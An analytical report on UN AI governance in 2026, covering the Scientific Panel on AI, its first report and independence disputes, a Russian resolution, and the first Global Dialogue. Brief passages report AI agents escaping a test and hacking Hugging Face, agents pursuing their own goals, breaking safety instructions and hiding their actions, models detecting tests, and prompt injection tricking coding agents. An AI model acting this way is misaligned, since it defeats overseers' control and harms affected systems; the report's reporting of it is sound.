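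In November Russia introduced a draft resolution in the Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic questions. The draft supported the work of the Panel and the Dialogue and reviewed their first year. Its co-sponsors were Belarus, Burkina Faso, Nicaragua and North Korea, according to Коммерсантъ's *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026), a report in a Russian business daily. The draft's 13 points excluded military uses, affirmed that states should protect human rights throughout the life of an AI system, and covered technology transfer and what Russia calls digital sovereignty.

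The committee approved the draft by 79 votes to 57. Russian reports gave 42 abstentions, while EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), citing the UN's press release, gave 47. Either way, the draft passed only because it needed just a simple majority. With 57 votes against, a two-thirds majority would have required 114 in favour.

Nine months after two states voted against the Panel's members in February, 57 states, many of them supporters of the Panel, voted against a text meant to support it. Ireland, speaking for the European Union, objected that the draft departed from an earlier commitment and tried to influence a separate UN digital process, presumably the review of the Global Digital Compact, before governments had discussed the substance. Canada, also speaking for Australia and New Zealand, said its objections were mainly procedural. Britain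 pointed out that the text did not have consensus. The United States complained that the draft favoured particular technologies, and Paraguay voted no again. Zambia abstained because nobody had secured the money for the poorest countries to take part properly in the next Dialogue.

Russia's delegate, Dmitry Chumakov, said that other states had accused Russia during the negotiations of setting up parallel talks, quoting selectively from the Co-Chairs' summary, and giving too much attention to open-source technology (РАПСИ, *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН одобрил российский проект резолюции по ИИ*, 2026). He said that Russia had removed the most difficult passages. The complaint about selective quotation matters because a government that gets its favourite parts of the summary into a resolution obtains the Assembly's endorsement for those parts alone.

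Chumakov denied that Moscow had set out to split the consensus on AI. In Коммерсантъ, he accused Western states of voting no to delay important decisions. Russia may well have wanted mainly to lead on a subject popular with developing countries. But a sponsor that cared most about the Panel and the Dialogue could have withdrawn the draft once it was clear that their strongest supporters in Europe would oppose it. Any government that wants to describe the two bodies as divisive can now cite the vote. The full Assembly is due to consider the draft in December 2026.

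### What great-power support amounts to

Governments can support a UN body in several ways, listed here roughly from least to most demanding: voting for it, attending its meetings, funding it, giving it evidence, and changing their policies because of its work. In the table, 0 means opposition or no visible support, 1 means limited support and 2 means clear support. The scores are judgements based on the record up to early December 2026.

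| Form of support | United States | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voting | 0: called the February vote and lost it | 2: voted for the Panel's members | 2: voted for the members and sponsored the November draft |
| Attending | 1: sent a White House adviser to the Dialogue | At least 1: took part | At least 1: took part |
| Funding | 0: owes the largest share of the UN budget but uses payment as pressure | 1: owes the second-largest share | 1: owes a small share |
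| Sharing evidence | 0: keeps its model testing in domestic programmes | 1: has invited others to pool methods for testing models | 0: no known contribution |
| Changing policy | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The attendance scores for China and Russia are the least certain. They are based on the statement by Tanner and colleagues that all 193 member states sat at the same table in Geneva, which may reflect who was invited rather than who attended.

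None of the three is known to have made a special donation to the AI bodies, so their funding scores depend on their ordinary dues. The United States owes 22% of the UN's regular budget, China about 20% and Russia about 2%. The Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, considered payments the most concrete sign of President Trump's hostility to the UN in 2025, though it noted that administrations of both parties have paid late. Paying dues is an obligation, so it is little evidence of enthusiasm for the Panel, but a late American payment hurts both AI bodies along with the rest of the UN's work.

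The scores on evidence leave out companies and universities, without which the Panel would have little to summarise. The American government could add a good deal of evidence. Its AI standards centre has agreements to evaluate models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI before release, and a presidential order of June 2026 created a classified process for identifying the most advanced models. China's one point is for an initiative that a Chinese research academy launched at a UN telecommunications summit in July, calling on organisations worldwide to share evaluation capabilities. The call was not addressed specifically to the Panel.

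None of the three countries has yet changed its policy because of the Panel or the Dialogue, but after one year this is little reason for criticism, since the Panel may not tell governments what to do. The June order gives American officials up to 30 days' access to new models before release, but the scheme is voluntary, rules out compulsory licences and did not result from the UN's work. Supporting the two bodies has been easy for China and Russia, because neither body has yet asked them for anything they would be reluctant to give. A request for details of how Chinese companies test their models, or a Panel report critical of state surveillance, would be a better test of their support than the February vote.

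## The panel's first report and the dispute over its independence, 2026

The Panel's 40 members were appointed in February 2026 and had less than five months to produce their first report, which came out on 1 July. The General Assembly had asked them to be independent but had not told them how to write a report, how to settle disagreements or what to do about a colleague with a stake in the subject. Much of the criticism since July has been about how they handled these matters.

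### The members and how they work

People from over 140 countries answered the open call for members in autumn 2025, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *FAQ*. The 40 members chosen come from 37 countries, and 19 of them are women. On 3 March they elected Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa as co-chairs. Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, won the 2018 Turing Award, computing's most prestigious prize, and often warns about the dangers of advanced AI. Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines, won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2021 and has spent a decade studying online disinformation. Most of the other members are computer scientists, but the panel also includes a philosopher, a physician and an economist.

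Nationality is a poor guide to where the members work. According to the biographies in the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Panel Members*, at least ten have posts at American universities or companies, though only two sit on the Panel as Americans. For example, Hoda Heidari of Iran teaches at Carnegie Mellon University and Adji Bousso Dieng of Senegal at Princeton. This makes the American fear of authoritarian influence over the Panel slightly less credible. It also means that some of the places for developing countries went to people whose laboratories are in rich countries.

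Other members are close to their governments. Yutaka Matsuo chairs an expert committee on AI strategy under Japan's Cabinet Office, and Andrei Neznamov, the member Ukraine objected to, chairs Russia's national commission on AI ethics. As UN "experts on mission", all 40 have promised not to take instructions from any government.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) says its members prepared the report in a three-day plenary and more than 60 online meetings. The UN's digital office coordinates the secretariat, although Tony Oweke, the former Kenyan negotiator, recalled in his article for the Council on Foreign Relations that governments had been unwilling to give it that role. Three drafting staff from the United Nations University answer to the Panel on content, and the UN cannot review or approve the findings.

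The members have done little in public to meet Britain's February request for written procedures. The Panel has not published the financial, professional and personal interests that members must disclose. The July report and the FAQ contain no voting threshold, procedure for dissent or rule on when a member must withdraw from a discussion, and the Panel does not seem to have issued any since. Oweke explains that the two co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs are responsible for issuing them.

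The European Union was stricter with its own scientific panel on AI. *Article 8 Rules of procedure* (2025) requires that panel to adopt rules, including rules on voting, by a simple majority of its members and to review them at least every two years.

### What the July report found

The report covers seven domains. The table gives one finding from each, with a limitation that the Panel also recorded.

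| Domain | Finding | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| AI science | The best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of 2,500 very hard questions, rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months | Some models can tell when they are taking a test |
| Science, health, education and agriculture | AI helped screen over 600,000 people in India for an eye disease caused by diabetes | Patients benefited because clinics were already there to treat them |
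| Economy | American workers aged 22 to 25 in exposed jobs saw a relative fall in employment of about 15% | Danish data show almost no effect |
| Security and environment | Attackers who hid instructions in files tricked AI coding agents in up to 84% of attempts | There is no standard way to report AI's use of energy and water |
| Human rights, information and democracy | Between 15% and 40% of claims from models optimised to persuade were probably misinformation, and false claims persuaded as well as true ones | Researchers poorly understand how single conversations add up to effects on society |
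| Culture, autonomy and child safety | Across 11 developing countries, an estimated 1.2 million children have had their images turned into sexualised deepfakes | Evidence of long-term effects on people is still emerging |
| Governance | Over 40 types of governance instrument exist | Few of them measure whether they work |

The Panel mainly argues that AI is improving faster than anyone can measure or govern it. According to one study it cites, the length of the software tasks that leading systems can complete doubles every four to seven months. Meanwhile, tests are becoming less reliable. Companies design most safety evaluations of their own products, models sometimes memorise the answers, and a growing number of tests are too easy to distinguish between the best models. Governments therefore face what the Panel calls an evidence dilemma, in which they must either act on too little evidence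 or wait for more and risk acting too late.

The Panel also stressed how few organisations make the important decisions. Private companies produced 91% of notable AI models in 2025. US institutions produced 59 notable models, Chinese institutions 35, and institutions in the rest of the world 13. Some 118 countries, mostly developing ones, take no part in the major discussions on governing AI.

The report is more favourable to AI in places than its critics suggest. It describes an experiment in which nearly a thousand secondary school students in Türkiye practised mathematics. Those with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better than those without one, and those with a tutoring version that gave hints did 127% better. In a later test, students who had used the ordinary chatbot had fallen behind, while those who had used the tutoring version largely avoided this. The lesson for education ministries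 is that the design of the tool matters more than access to it.

### Uncertainty and disagreement

The Panel listed seven areas in which it could not draw confident conclusions, including the effects of AI on jobs, the risk that terrorists could use it to create a pandemic, and whether governance instruments work. It was most open about disagreement on economics. Published forecasts range from a productivity gain of under 1% over ten years to a full-automation scenario in which output rises tenfold while real wages fall sharply. The Panel added that experts disagree mainly about how labour markets will absorb AI and much less about whether AI will advance.

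Elsewhere, readers cannot easily tell how sure the members were. The UN's climate panel defines the terms it attaches to findings, so that "likely" means a probability of at least 66%. The AI Panel has no such scale, and it did not record which findings its members disputed. Its disclaimer describes a "broad consensus" and adds that no member need endorse every point. The members affirmed their "broad, but not unilateral, agreement", where "unilateral" was presumably meant to be "unanimous". But when Ressa presented the report to journalists, she called it "the minimum we all agree on", according to a UN transcript. The two descriptions cannot both be quite right, and the difference matters to a government that wants to know whether all 40 members supported a particular warning or only 25 did.

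Ressa also explained that a group of 40 builds "toward the center" rather than drifting towards the most alarming claim. Government delegates in the weapons talks shorten texts in a similar way. The scientists were under less pressure, since no known rule let a member who disliked a sentence block the report, and that member could dissent publicly afterwards.

### The refusal to recommend policy

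At the launch, journalists repeatedly asked what governments should do. One asked why the Panel had not proposed an international body to test models before release. The question was topical because the United States had just let Anthropic restore two models that it had forced the company to switch off. Bengio replied that recommendations would make the Panel's work "very politicized" and damage its ability to provide evidence. He argued that mixing truth with preferences distorts the truth. Ressa said the report was usable in "Washington and Beijing and Manila" because it avoided prescriptions.

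The members did not strictly follow this rule. They wrote that companies need legal incentives to develop safer systems, that the most urgent shift in governance is from moderating content to regulating the systems that spread it, and that a UN platform is "one promising option" for talks between AI developers and governments. They also suggested that a global AI fund proposed by the Secretary-General "may help". Tech Policy Press' *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration But UN's Vision Entrenches It* treats the fund as the Panel's own proposed response, which overstates the members' cautious wording. Still, a statement about what is "needed" is in effect a recommendation, and a government that disliked it could fairly call it one.

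### The brief on the OpenAI incident

The resolution also lets the Panel issue thematic briefs between annual reports. The Panel published the first on 21 September 2026, about two months after OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face. In the Panel press release *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), Bengio said researchers had long warned of three conditions that could together lead to a loss of control: an AI system with a goal its developers did not intend, the ability to pursue that goal, and an environment that allows it. He said all three had occurred in a real system that summer.

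The members concluded that somebody had neglected basic cybersecurity, but they were more worried that current training methods can produce agents that adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they have done. They thought safeguards designed today might fail against systems that can understand and plan around them. The members did not predict a severe loss of control, but they also refused to treat uncertainty about it as evidence of safety.

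The brief was a good test of the Panel's independence. It criticised a leading American company's practices in the week heads of government met in New York, and no government had to approve it. Two days later Bengio took the subject to the Security Council. But the Panel released the brief as an "advance unedited version", and Oweke points out that briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than annual reports. The members also suggested that AI safety may be becoming a matter of "collective security", a term from the UN's work on war and peace. The Panel's mandate excludes military AI, and this suggestion comes close to that limit.

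The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI plans further briefs, including ones on child safety, the environment and the effectiveness of governance instruments. Its next annual report will inform the second Dialogue in May 2027, according to the Panel's *Preliminary Report* page.

### How the climate panel differs

Journalists and diplomats often compare the Panel with the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which has assessed climate research since 1988. Oweke describes how the two are organised. *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) adds details on approval and conflicts of interest.

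| Step | Climate panel | AI Panel |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the questions | Governments help define them | The members choose, within a broad mandate |
| Setting the rules | A plenary of all member governments | The co-chairs and vice-chairs |
| Writing | Experts | The 40 members, with drafting staff |
| Reviewing drafts | Outside experts and governments | No compulsory review; members may consult outside experts informally |
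| Approving the summary | Governments, line by line | The members, by "broad consensus" |
| Declaring interests | Confidential forms, which a standing committee reviews | Compulsory disclosure, but no published forms and no known committee |
| Time | Six to seven years per cycle | One year; about three months for the first report |

In line-by-line approval, delegates and scientists go through the summary for policymakers together until no government objects to any sentence. The scientists remain responsible for the science and for the much longer report behind the summary. The process is laborious, but it leads governments to accept the findings as their own. A minister whose delegation has accepted a sentence about sea levels cannot easily dismiss it later as the opinion of foreign professors, and negotiators can use it as a starting point.

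Governments do not always stand by findings they have approved. In October 2018 they approved the climate panel's summary on the effects of 1.5°C of warming. Two months later, Kuwait, Russia, Saudi Arabia and the United States refused to let the UN climate conference in Poland "welcome" the report. Approval also gives any government a chance to weaken the wording, and Bengio mentioned the wrangling over wording as a reason to keep the AI Panel's science separate from policy.

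For AI, the delay might be worse than the wrangling. If the length of tasks that AI can handle kept doubling every seven months, it would grow more than a thousandfold over a six-year cycle. A summary published on that timetable would describe systems that nobody used any more. An annual report has a milder form of the same problem, as the Panel recognised when it called some of its figures a floor.

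The panel worked quickly, which also led to small errors in the July report. According to the executive summary, over 60% of jobs in 2018 were new compared with 1945. The main text puts the share at roughly 60%, compares with 1940, and covers only the United States. The report also describes a surge of 1,000% in monthly security fixes to the Firefox browser, but they rose from between 20 and 30 to 423, an increase of at least 1,300%. These errors do not change the conclusions, but a few rounds of outside review would probably have caught them, and perhaps more serious ones.

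António Guterres said at the launch that "we can no longer say we did not know". This is true, but governments can still say they never agreed to the report. The AI Panel did without their sign-off so that no government could delay or cut its report. Given how the weapons talks have gone, this looks like a good trade-off, at least while the great powers disagree about whether the UN should deal with AI at all.

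Some academics had wanted a compromise. Morse, Trager and Lall (2025) aimed to balance rigour with legitimacy in *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*. The Oxford paper *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed a council of 40 governments alongside a committee of 15 to 20 technical experts and four working groups. A council that size might have given governments some ownership without involving all 193, but those left out would have had less reason to feel bound.

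### The argument over independence

Oweke counts four members whose main jobs are at big American technology companies: Joëlle Barral of Google DeepMind, Maximilian Nickel of Meta, Girmaw Abebe Tadesse of Microsoft and Silvio Savarese of Salesforce. Neznamov is a managing director at Sberbank, a Russian bank that develops its own AI models. The European Union chose differently here too. A recital in its rules provides that experts on its panel should be independent of any provider of AI systems (European Union, 2025).

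The case for including company researchers is that they know things others do not. If 91% of notable models come from private companies, a panel without anyone from those companies would struggle to understand the models. Members also serve in a personal capacity, and four of the 40 cannot dictate the report. The report shows little sign of deference to the companies, since the Panel wrote that assurance of safety depends largely on developers' goodwill and described a teenager's suicide after conversations with a chatbot.

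These answers are reasonable, but public disclosure is still needed. For example, the page on open-source AI mentions Google's Gemma, Meta's Llama and Sberbank's GigaChat, all products of companies that employ panel members. They appear in a long list, and the mentions are probably innocent. But without published declarations or a rule on recusal, readers cannot know whether an employee of one of those companies drafted the passage.

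Tucker and colleagues, of Umeå University in Sweden, published their criticism a week after the report. They are unlikely to oppose the idea of a panel, since one of them, Virginia Dignum, had served on the UN advisory body that first recommended creating it. They complain that the Panel asks for trust without showing how it has earned it. They want it to publish its method for reaching conclusions, present competing views where members disagree, and release itemised declarations of interests. They also want it to be funded from a pooled fund and separated from the UN's digital office, which has its own policies to promote.

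On one point they already had an answer. They found it unclear whether governments could filter the Panel's findings or set its agenda, but the FAQ rules out UN review and lets the members choose the topics of their briefs. On money and interests their criticism stands. The report thanks Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a philanthropic fund built on technology wealth, without giving amounts or conditions. The donor governments all have at least one national on the Panel. There is no evidence that this influenced the text, as the critics themselves accept. (Tech Policy Press, which published their article, has also received Omidyar money, as its editors disclosed.)

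The funding dispute grew in September. *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) alleged that the Panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, whose systems the Panel had assessed. According to the headline, the UN then acknowledged "conflicts" of interest. That is not an admission that the conflicts changed any finding, and a duty to disclose interests assumes that members will have some. But a public register in March would have done more for trust than an acknowledgement after a newspaper investigation.

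The critics also objected to the Panel's evidence. Tucker and colleagues noted that the Panel criticised companies for assessing themselves, then relied heavily on material from those companies and people close to them. The flyingpenguin blog post *Four Integrity Failures in UN Preliminary Report on AI* gives the example of a two-page box on Mythos, an Anthropic model that is very good at finding software flaws. The box's claims about Mythos rest on two Anthropic pages and a post from Mozilla, which took part in Anthropic's programme. The criticism is partly fair, because the Panel's members should have said in the text where the claims came from. But anyone can check whether a flaw in Firefox was real and whether Mozilla fixed it, so the evidence is better than ordinary marketing.

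Another complaint is that the report pays too much attention to frontier AI and catastrophic risk, subjects that some prominent members already study. The reference list gives this some support. The International AI Safety Report 2026, whose first author is Bengio, appears there twice, and the Panel cites it for several central claims, including the evidence dilemma. Leading scientists can hardly avoid citing themselves when surveying their own field, but a published method for choosing topics would make those citations easier to defend.

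Salvaggio (2026) argues in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* that policies based on the Panel's definition of AI will overlook the people responsible for a system. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, defined AI systems in 2019 as working towards "human-defined objectives", but dropped "human-defined" in 2023. In the Panel's definition, AI systems "perceive, learn and act", with no mention of objectives or of anybody who designed them.

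The Panel partly answers Salvaggio elsewhere in the report, where it calls persuasion by AI "engineered, not inevitable" and traces most harm to decisions about design and deployment. Salvaggio quotes the passage on design and deployment with approval but thinks the definition undermines it. He has a point about how governments use such texts, because officials are more likely to copy a definition into a law than a bullet point from page 38. He also believes warnings about dangerously powerful AI are free advertising for the companies that make it. On that view, even the severe September brief would not prove that the Panel is independent of the industry, which makes his charge very hard to rebut.

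A research centre at Fudan University in Shanghai was more favourable, praising experts from different countries and disciplines for reaching a high degree of consensus in such a short time. Tucker and colleagues regard that consensus as a weakness. They are right that a scientific panel should show where its members disagree, but in a first report, agreement between American, Chinese and Russian members was informative because governments had shown so little sign of agreeing.

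### Would shared evidence have helped the weapons talks?

The autonomous weapons talks have never had an independent panel. In the expert group, the same government delegates assess the technology and bargain over the rules, and any one of them can remove a factual statement from the report. Bengio wanted to avoid this mixture of truth and preferences.

Independent scientists could have helped with definitions by describing the main types of autonomous weapon and explaining which ones a person can still stop after launch. Even if Russia had rejected their description, it could not have blocked its publication, and Russia's 2023 call for more discussion would have looked weaker. Scientists could also have examined the American argument that more accurate targeting spares civilians, which is partly a question of fact.

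However, delegates mainly disagreed about whether the law should require human control over the use of force, which is not a factual question. The objectors also did not lack information, since the United States and Britain had already adopted at home several of the principles they resisted in Geneva.

From 1976, a group of scientific experts met in Geneva to work out how seismometers around the world could detect underground nuclear tests. Their work did not bring about a ban while the nuclear powers still wanted to test, but when those governments negotiated one in the 1990s, much of the design for a monitoring network was ready. A scientific panel on autonomous weapons might similarly have shortened negotiations once the military powers wanted them.

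The AI Panel cannot take on this role. Its members read the non-military limit strictly and excluded autonomous weapons and military chemical and biological risks from the July report. They did include the box on Mythos, although undiscovered software flaws are as useful to armed forces as to banks. Even with a wider mandate, they would have had little to work with, because their task is to summarise existing research, and armed forces publish much less about how their weapons perform than AI companies do about their models.

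## The first Global Dialogue and its summary, July to September 2026

The Panel presented its report to governments in Geneva on 6 July 2026, the opening day of the first Global Dialogue. For two days, ministers, officials, companies and campaign groups discussed AI without negotiating a text. The Co-Chairs, Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia, then wrote an 18-page summary, which they released on 8 September.

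### What people wanted from the meeting

Regional, thematic and online consultations had been under way since January. The founding resolution lists seven subjects for the Dialogue, which the Co-Chairs grouped under four themes: the opportunities and implications of AI, the divides between countries, safe and trustworthy AI, and human rights. According to the UN's FAQ on the Dialogue, this grouping did not reopen the seven subjects.

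Anyone could also send in written answers to a set of questions, including what would make the first Dialogue a success. The organisers had received 1,532 submissions by the 30 April deadline. ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026), a press release from the UN's telecommunications agency, reports that governments were the only group to put capacity-building first. Most other groups put safety first.

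The difference is easy to understand because most countries import their AI, and many of their governments worry more about being left out than about what the most advanced systems might do. The ITU gave no margins, so the gap between first and second place may have been small. It also described the wish for the process to continue as an area of consensus, based on more than 500 submissions. That is about a third of the total, and the Assembly had already decided that the Dialogue would meet every year.

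Two submissions show how widely hopes for the Dialogue differed. CCIA (2026), a trade association of technology companies, wanted a forum where industry would take part "on equal footing with governments". The Global South Alliance, in *GSA Written submission to the UNGD April 2026* (2026), wanted governments to agree on "AI red lines", meaning uses of AI that nobody should permit, and on how to implement moratoria on dangerous systems. The founding resolution provided for the discussion CCIA wanted but not for the decisions the alliance wanted. The organisers did not always make this clear. López told journalists in April that the process should bring governments and others together, and Digital Watch's *UN prepares first Global Dialogue on AI governance ahead of Geneva meeting* gave its aim as "tangible outcomes".

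### Two days in Geneva

Attendance was high, although the published figures differ. The Co-Chairs' summary lists more than 3,000 participants, including delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. At the closing ceremony, Tammsaar cited more than 4,200 registered participants and nearly 170 member states. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, from the European Union's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives the number of countries as more than 170. Tammsaar's participant figure may be higher because it includes people who registered but did not attend.

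Even the lower count is well above the 96 states that attended the New York consultations on autonomous weapons in May 2025, which were open to the same governments. But with 163 delegations present, about 30 UN members stayed away, so the UN's claim that the Dialogue "brings together all 193" is true only of who was invited. Money was one obstacle for poorer countries. The UN lists two German political foundations, the ASEAN Foundation and the Slovak foreign ministry as contributors that helped participants from developing countries to attend.

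The programme had twelve sessions. Governments gave statements after the opening speeches and the Panel's presentation, and these ran over into the second day. Each theme had a session chaired jointly by a government representative and a non-governmental one, with speakers who had signed up in advance. A United Nations transcript shows that the organisers hoped these sessions would produce possible priority actions for the Co-Chairs to consider. The last plenary, called the "Dialogue of Dialogues", was supposed to bring together the points from the earlier discussions.

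In practice there was little time for an exchange. The automatic transcript in the UN's *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward* shows the last plenary ending with a series of prepared statements from Chile, Russia, Romania and others. López said afterwards that she hoped there would be more time to listen to all the speakers, and the moderator asked everyone to leave quickly because the meeting had overrun. This was always likely at a two-day meeting with 163 delegations, since five-minute statements from each would have taken more than 13 hours.

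The statements still show what governments wanted. *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), an analysis by three international lawyers on the law journal blog EJIL: Talk!, compares them. The Group of 77 and China did not mention human rights, dignity or freedom. Neither did Türkiye, Japan, or a group of states that promotes cooperation on capacity-building. The European Union, Australia and Uruguay all called for AI grounded in human rights law. The lawyers conclude that a global approach based on human rights "divides jurisdictions".

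That conclusion may be a little strong. A government can leave a subject out of a short speech without opposing it, and all of these governments had accepted human rights as one of the seven subjects in the founding resolution. The countries also do not split neatly by wealth, since Japan is on one side and Uruguay, a member of the Group of 77, is on the other. The Group of 77's omission is the most revealing because a joint statement includes what its members most want to say together, and they evidently preferred to talk about development.

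According to a United Nations transcript, one speaker pointed out that 5G networks reach 70% of people in Asia and the Pacific but 12% in Africa, and that Africa attracted 3% of the world's investment in data centres in 2024. The speaker wanted countries to make their rules compatible on matters such as testing and incident reporting, with each country phasing them in as its institutions allowed, but warned governments not to use their national circumstances as an excuse for rules that nobody else could work with.

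Russia's deputy minister for digital development complained that developers, cloud providers and chipmakers restrict access to the most advanced technology. He said Russia was ready to share its experience with other countries while respecting their "cultural codes", and to work with them on joint projects. Romania welcomed the talks between the leading AI powers and wanted humans to keep the final say wherever AI could do the most damage. The United States, which opposes global governance of AI, sent a White House adviser.

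António Guterres announced a network through which research centres would help each other build capacity, and pressed for a global fund for AI. The UN could start by coordinating the work of its own bodies. A UNESCO official told the meeting that 66 of them were running 623 capacity-building initiatives on AI, of which only 87, or 14%, involved more than one body.

### The AI Child Safety Pledge

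Guterres's most widely reported proposal was the AI Child Safety Pledge. Contrary to some accounts, states did not adopt it at the Dialogue. The meeting had no procedure for adopting it.

Guterres put the pledge forward in his opening speech, saying "No child should be a guinea pig for unregulated AI." He was mainly asking companies to prove that any system children can use is safe and to show zero tolerance for sexual abuse. UN News (2026) calls the pledge a "call" by the Secretary-General. The UN's FAQ, updated since October, still lists it among the things he "announced" and mentions no adoption by states.

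The confusion probably comes from the next day, when a group of governments launched a coalition on children's rights and AI. The coalition is a separate body with its own founding declaration. Its member states, which include Austria, Brazil, Canada and the two countries that chaired the Dialogue, have made commitments. According to the French Foreign Ministry's *Launch of the Coalition for Children's Rights and Protection*, the pledge "will find its place within the coalition's work". The future tense suggests that even the coalition had not yet adopted the pledge. A reader who saw only the headline of 5Rights' *Leaders recommit to protecting children's rights at first UN AI Summit* could easily have mistaken the two for one agreement.

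5Rights, a children's rights organisation, had campaigned with more than 120 organisations and experts for governments to ban manipulative practices and to require proof of safety before companies release a product. Governments would have to change their laws to do this. A company that only signs a pledge can later stop honouring it, and no state has promised the UN that it will step in if it does.

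Still, a firmer agreement looks most likely on child safety. France had already made it a priority of its G7 presidency. Tanner and colleagues list G7 commitments on designing systems to suit a child's age and acting together against AI-generated abuse material. The United States is the government most opposed to UN rules on AI, but it belongs to the G7, so it does not seem to object to international cooperation on this harm.

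### What the Co-Chairs wrote

At the closing ceremony, Tammsaar said the summary "must reflect faithfully both the convergence and the diversity of views expressed". The Co-Chairs named four areas of what they called "emerging convergence", which the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* sets out. In short:

- AI holds great promise and has wide-ranging implications, provided that people weigh its opportunities against its risks and that countries build capacity as well as gaining access.
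- Gaps in computing power, data, skills and institutions still shape which countries benefit, so sustained investment and cooperation are essential.
- Human rights, and especially the protection of children, "must be considered" throughout the life of an AI system.
- Governing AI is beyond any one government or company, so countries need to cooperate more, and the UN is a "distinctive convening platform" for that.

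Comparing these four points with the seven subjects that governments had agreed in 2025 to discuss helps show how much they had converged.

| Subject in the founding resolution | Is it in the four convergences? | How the Co-Chairs put it |
|---|---|---|
| Safe, secure and trustworthy AI | Not by name | Opportunities "weighed against" risks; children protected from harm |
| Capacity-building | Yes, in two of the four | "Capacity, not access alone" |
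| Social, economic and other implications | Yes | Repeats the resolution's list of implications |
| Interoperability of different countries' approaches | Yes | Cooperation to advance "inclusive and interoperable approaches" |
| Human rights | Yes | "Must be considered" |
| Transparency, accountability and human oversight | No | – |
| Open-source software, open data and open models | No | At most, "access to relevant technologies" |

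The most striking gap in the convergences is safety. Most groups outside government had ranked it first, and a quarter of the thematic programme dealt with it. At the closing ceremony, Tammsaar mentioned discussions of "a shared minimum baseline and common technical standards", but the convergences contain none of that language. The closest equivalent is the phrase about interoperable approaches. Capacity-building, governments' first choice, appears in two of the four convergences. The Co-Chairs may simply have reported accurately that governments agreed on capacity-building but not on safety.

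Open-source AI is missing too. This omission probably also reflects a real disagreement, because in November other states accused Russia of giving open-source AI too much attention in a draft resolution.

The wording is cautious even where the Co-Chairs found agreement. They say that human rights must be "considered", but not what governments should do after considering them. They call sustained investment "essential" without saying who should pay for it. In the fourth point of their list of convergences, they say that more cooperation is needed to "identify areas of possible convergence", which amounts to admitting that governments still disagree about what to govern together.

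They also disagree about institutions. The fourth point makes the UN a convener and asks for more "coherence and complementarity among existing initiatives". It does not propose a new body or give the UN authority over existing ones. The G7, the OECD, China's new organisation in Shanghai and the American-led Pax Silica could all continue under that wording, and few of their member governments would object to it.

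### Why no state could block the summary

Governments do not approve the summary, so a delegation that disliked a sentence could complain to López or Tammsaar but could not delay publication. For the same reason, the 18-page summary binds no state. The UN describes the four convergences as "the 2026 Co-Chairs' own observations" and says that the Dialogue "is not a negotiating forum".

The AI Dialogue's summary had the same legal value as the chair's summaries from the autonomous weapons talks in 2020 and 2021. Those earlier summaries were a sign of failure because the states had set out to agree on a report, whereas the Dialogue was meant to produce a summary. This design is sensible, but it also means that the Dialogue avoided deadlock partly by aiming for a result that nobody could block.

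If the consensus rule had applied, most of the first three points would probably have survived, since they stay close to language that governments had accepted in 2025. But the United States, which considers the UN the wrong venue for AI governance, could have blocked the fourth point's sentence on the UN's role. The procedure therefore protected at least one sentence of some importance and spared governments a long negotiation over the rest.

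However, the Co-Chairs did not use their freedom to write a bold summary. As serving ambassadors, they had to work with the other missions every day, and embarrassing a large group of states would have made the next Dialogue harder. Chairs who need governments to return tend to write something all of them can accept, even when those governments have no veto.

A summary can still gain influence later if governments cite it. The November dispute over Russia's selective quotation suggests that governments care what the Co-Chairs write, at least when someone proposes that the Assembly endorse it.

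### Judging a meeting that could not decide anything

Supporters mostly praise the Dialogue for bringing so many countries together. The EU's diplomatic service called it a milestone. Aneja and Gupta (2026), in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, saw a "rare opportunity" when countries have fewer and fewer places to cooperate. The praise is fair, because that is what the Assembly had asked for. Many of the governments present have no seat at the G7 or the OECD, and López recalled a delegate from a small country who had come to Geneva "not to be a footnote".

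Other claims overstate what the meeting had the power to do. Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026) reported that the Dialogue itself had "called for" a global system. Guterres and some participants did so, but the Dialogue adopted no text and so could not make a collective call. Tammsaar had hoped that the Dialogue would "spark AI's San Francisco moment". In San Francisco in 1945, 50 governments spent two months negotiating the UN Charter and signed it as a binding treaty, whereas the Geneva meeting was closer to a first conversation about whether to hold such a conference.

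He set a better standard in his closing speech, where he said that the gap was no longer one of principles but of "practical mechanisms". The four convergences fall short of that standard because they are principles. The mechanisms that did emerge, such as the capacity-building network, came from the Secretary-General and participating institutions. The UN also counts more than 350 commitments, announcements and initiatives on its Partnerships Hub website. These are voluntary, and some are only announcements, so the total is a poor measure of what anybody will do.

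According to CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue*, five coalitions of campaign groups asked the Co-Chairs to include red lines in the summary against biometric mass surveillance, social scoring, manipulative design, the use of AI for lethal force, and AI that makes chemical, biological or nuclear threats worse. The Co-Chairs could have recorded that some participants wanted these prohibitions, but had no power to impose them. The red line on lethal force was also outside the Dialogue's mandate, which excludes military AI. Guterres seems not to have kept strictly to that limit in his opening speech either, judging by UNRIC's report on it, *From AI to ‘killer robots’*. People who care about autonomous weapons will evidently keep raising them in the AI track, even though governments have excluded the subject.

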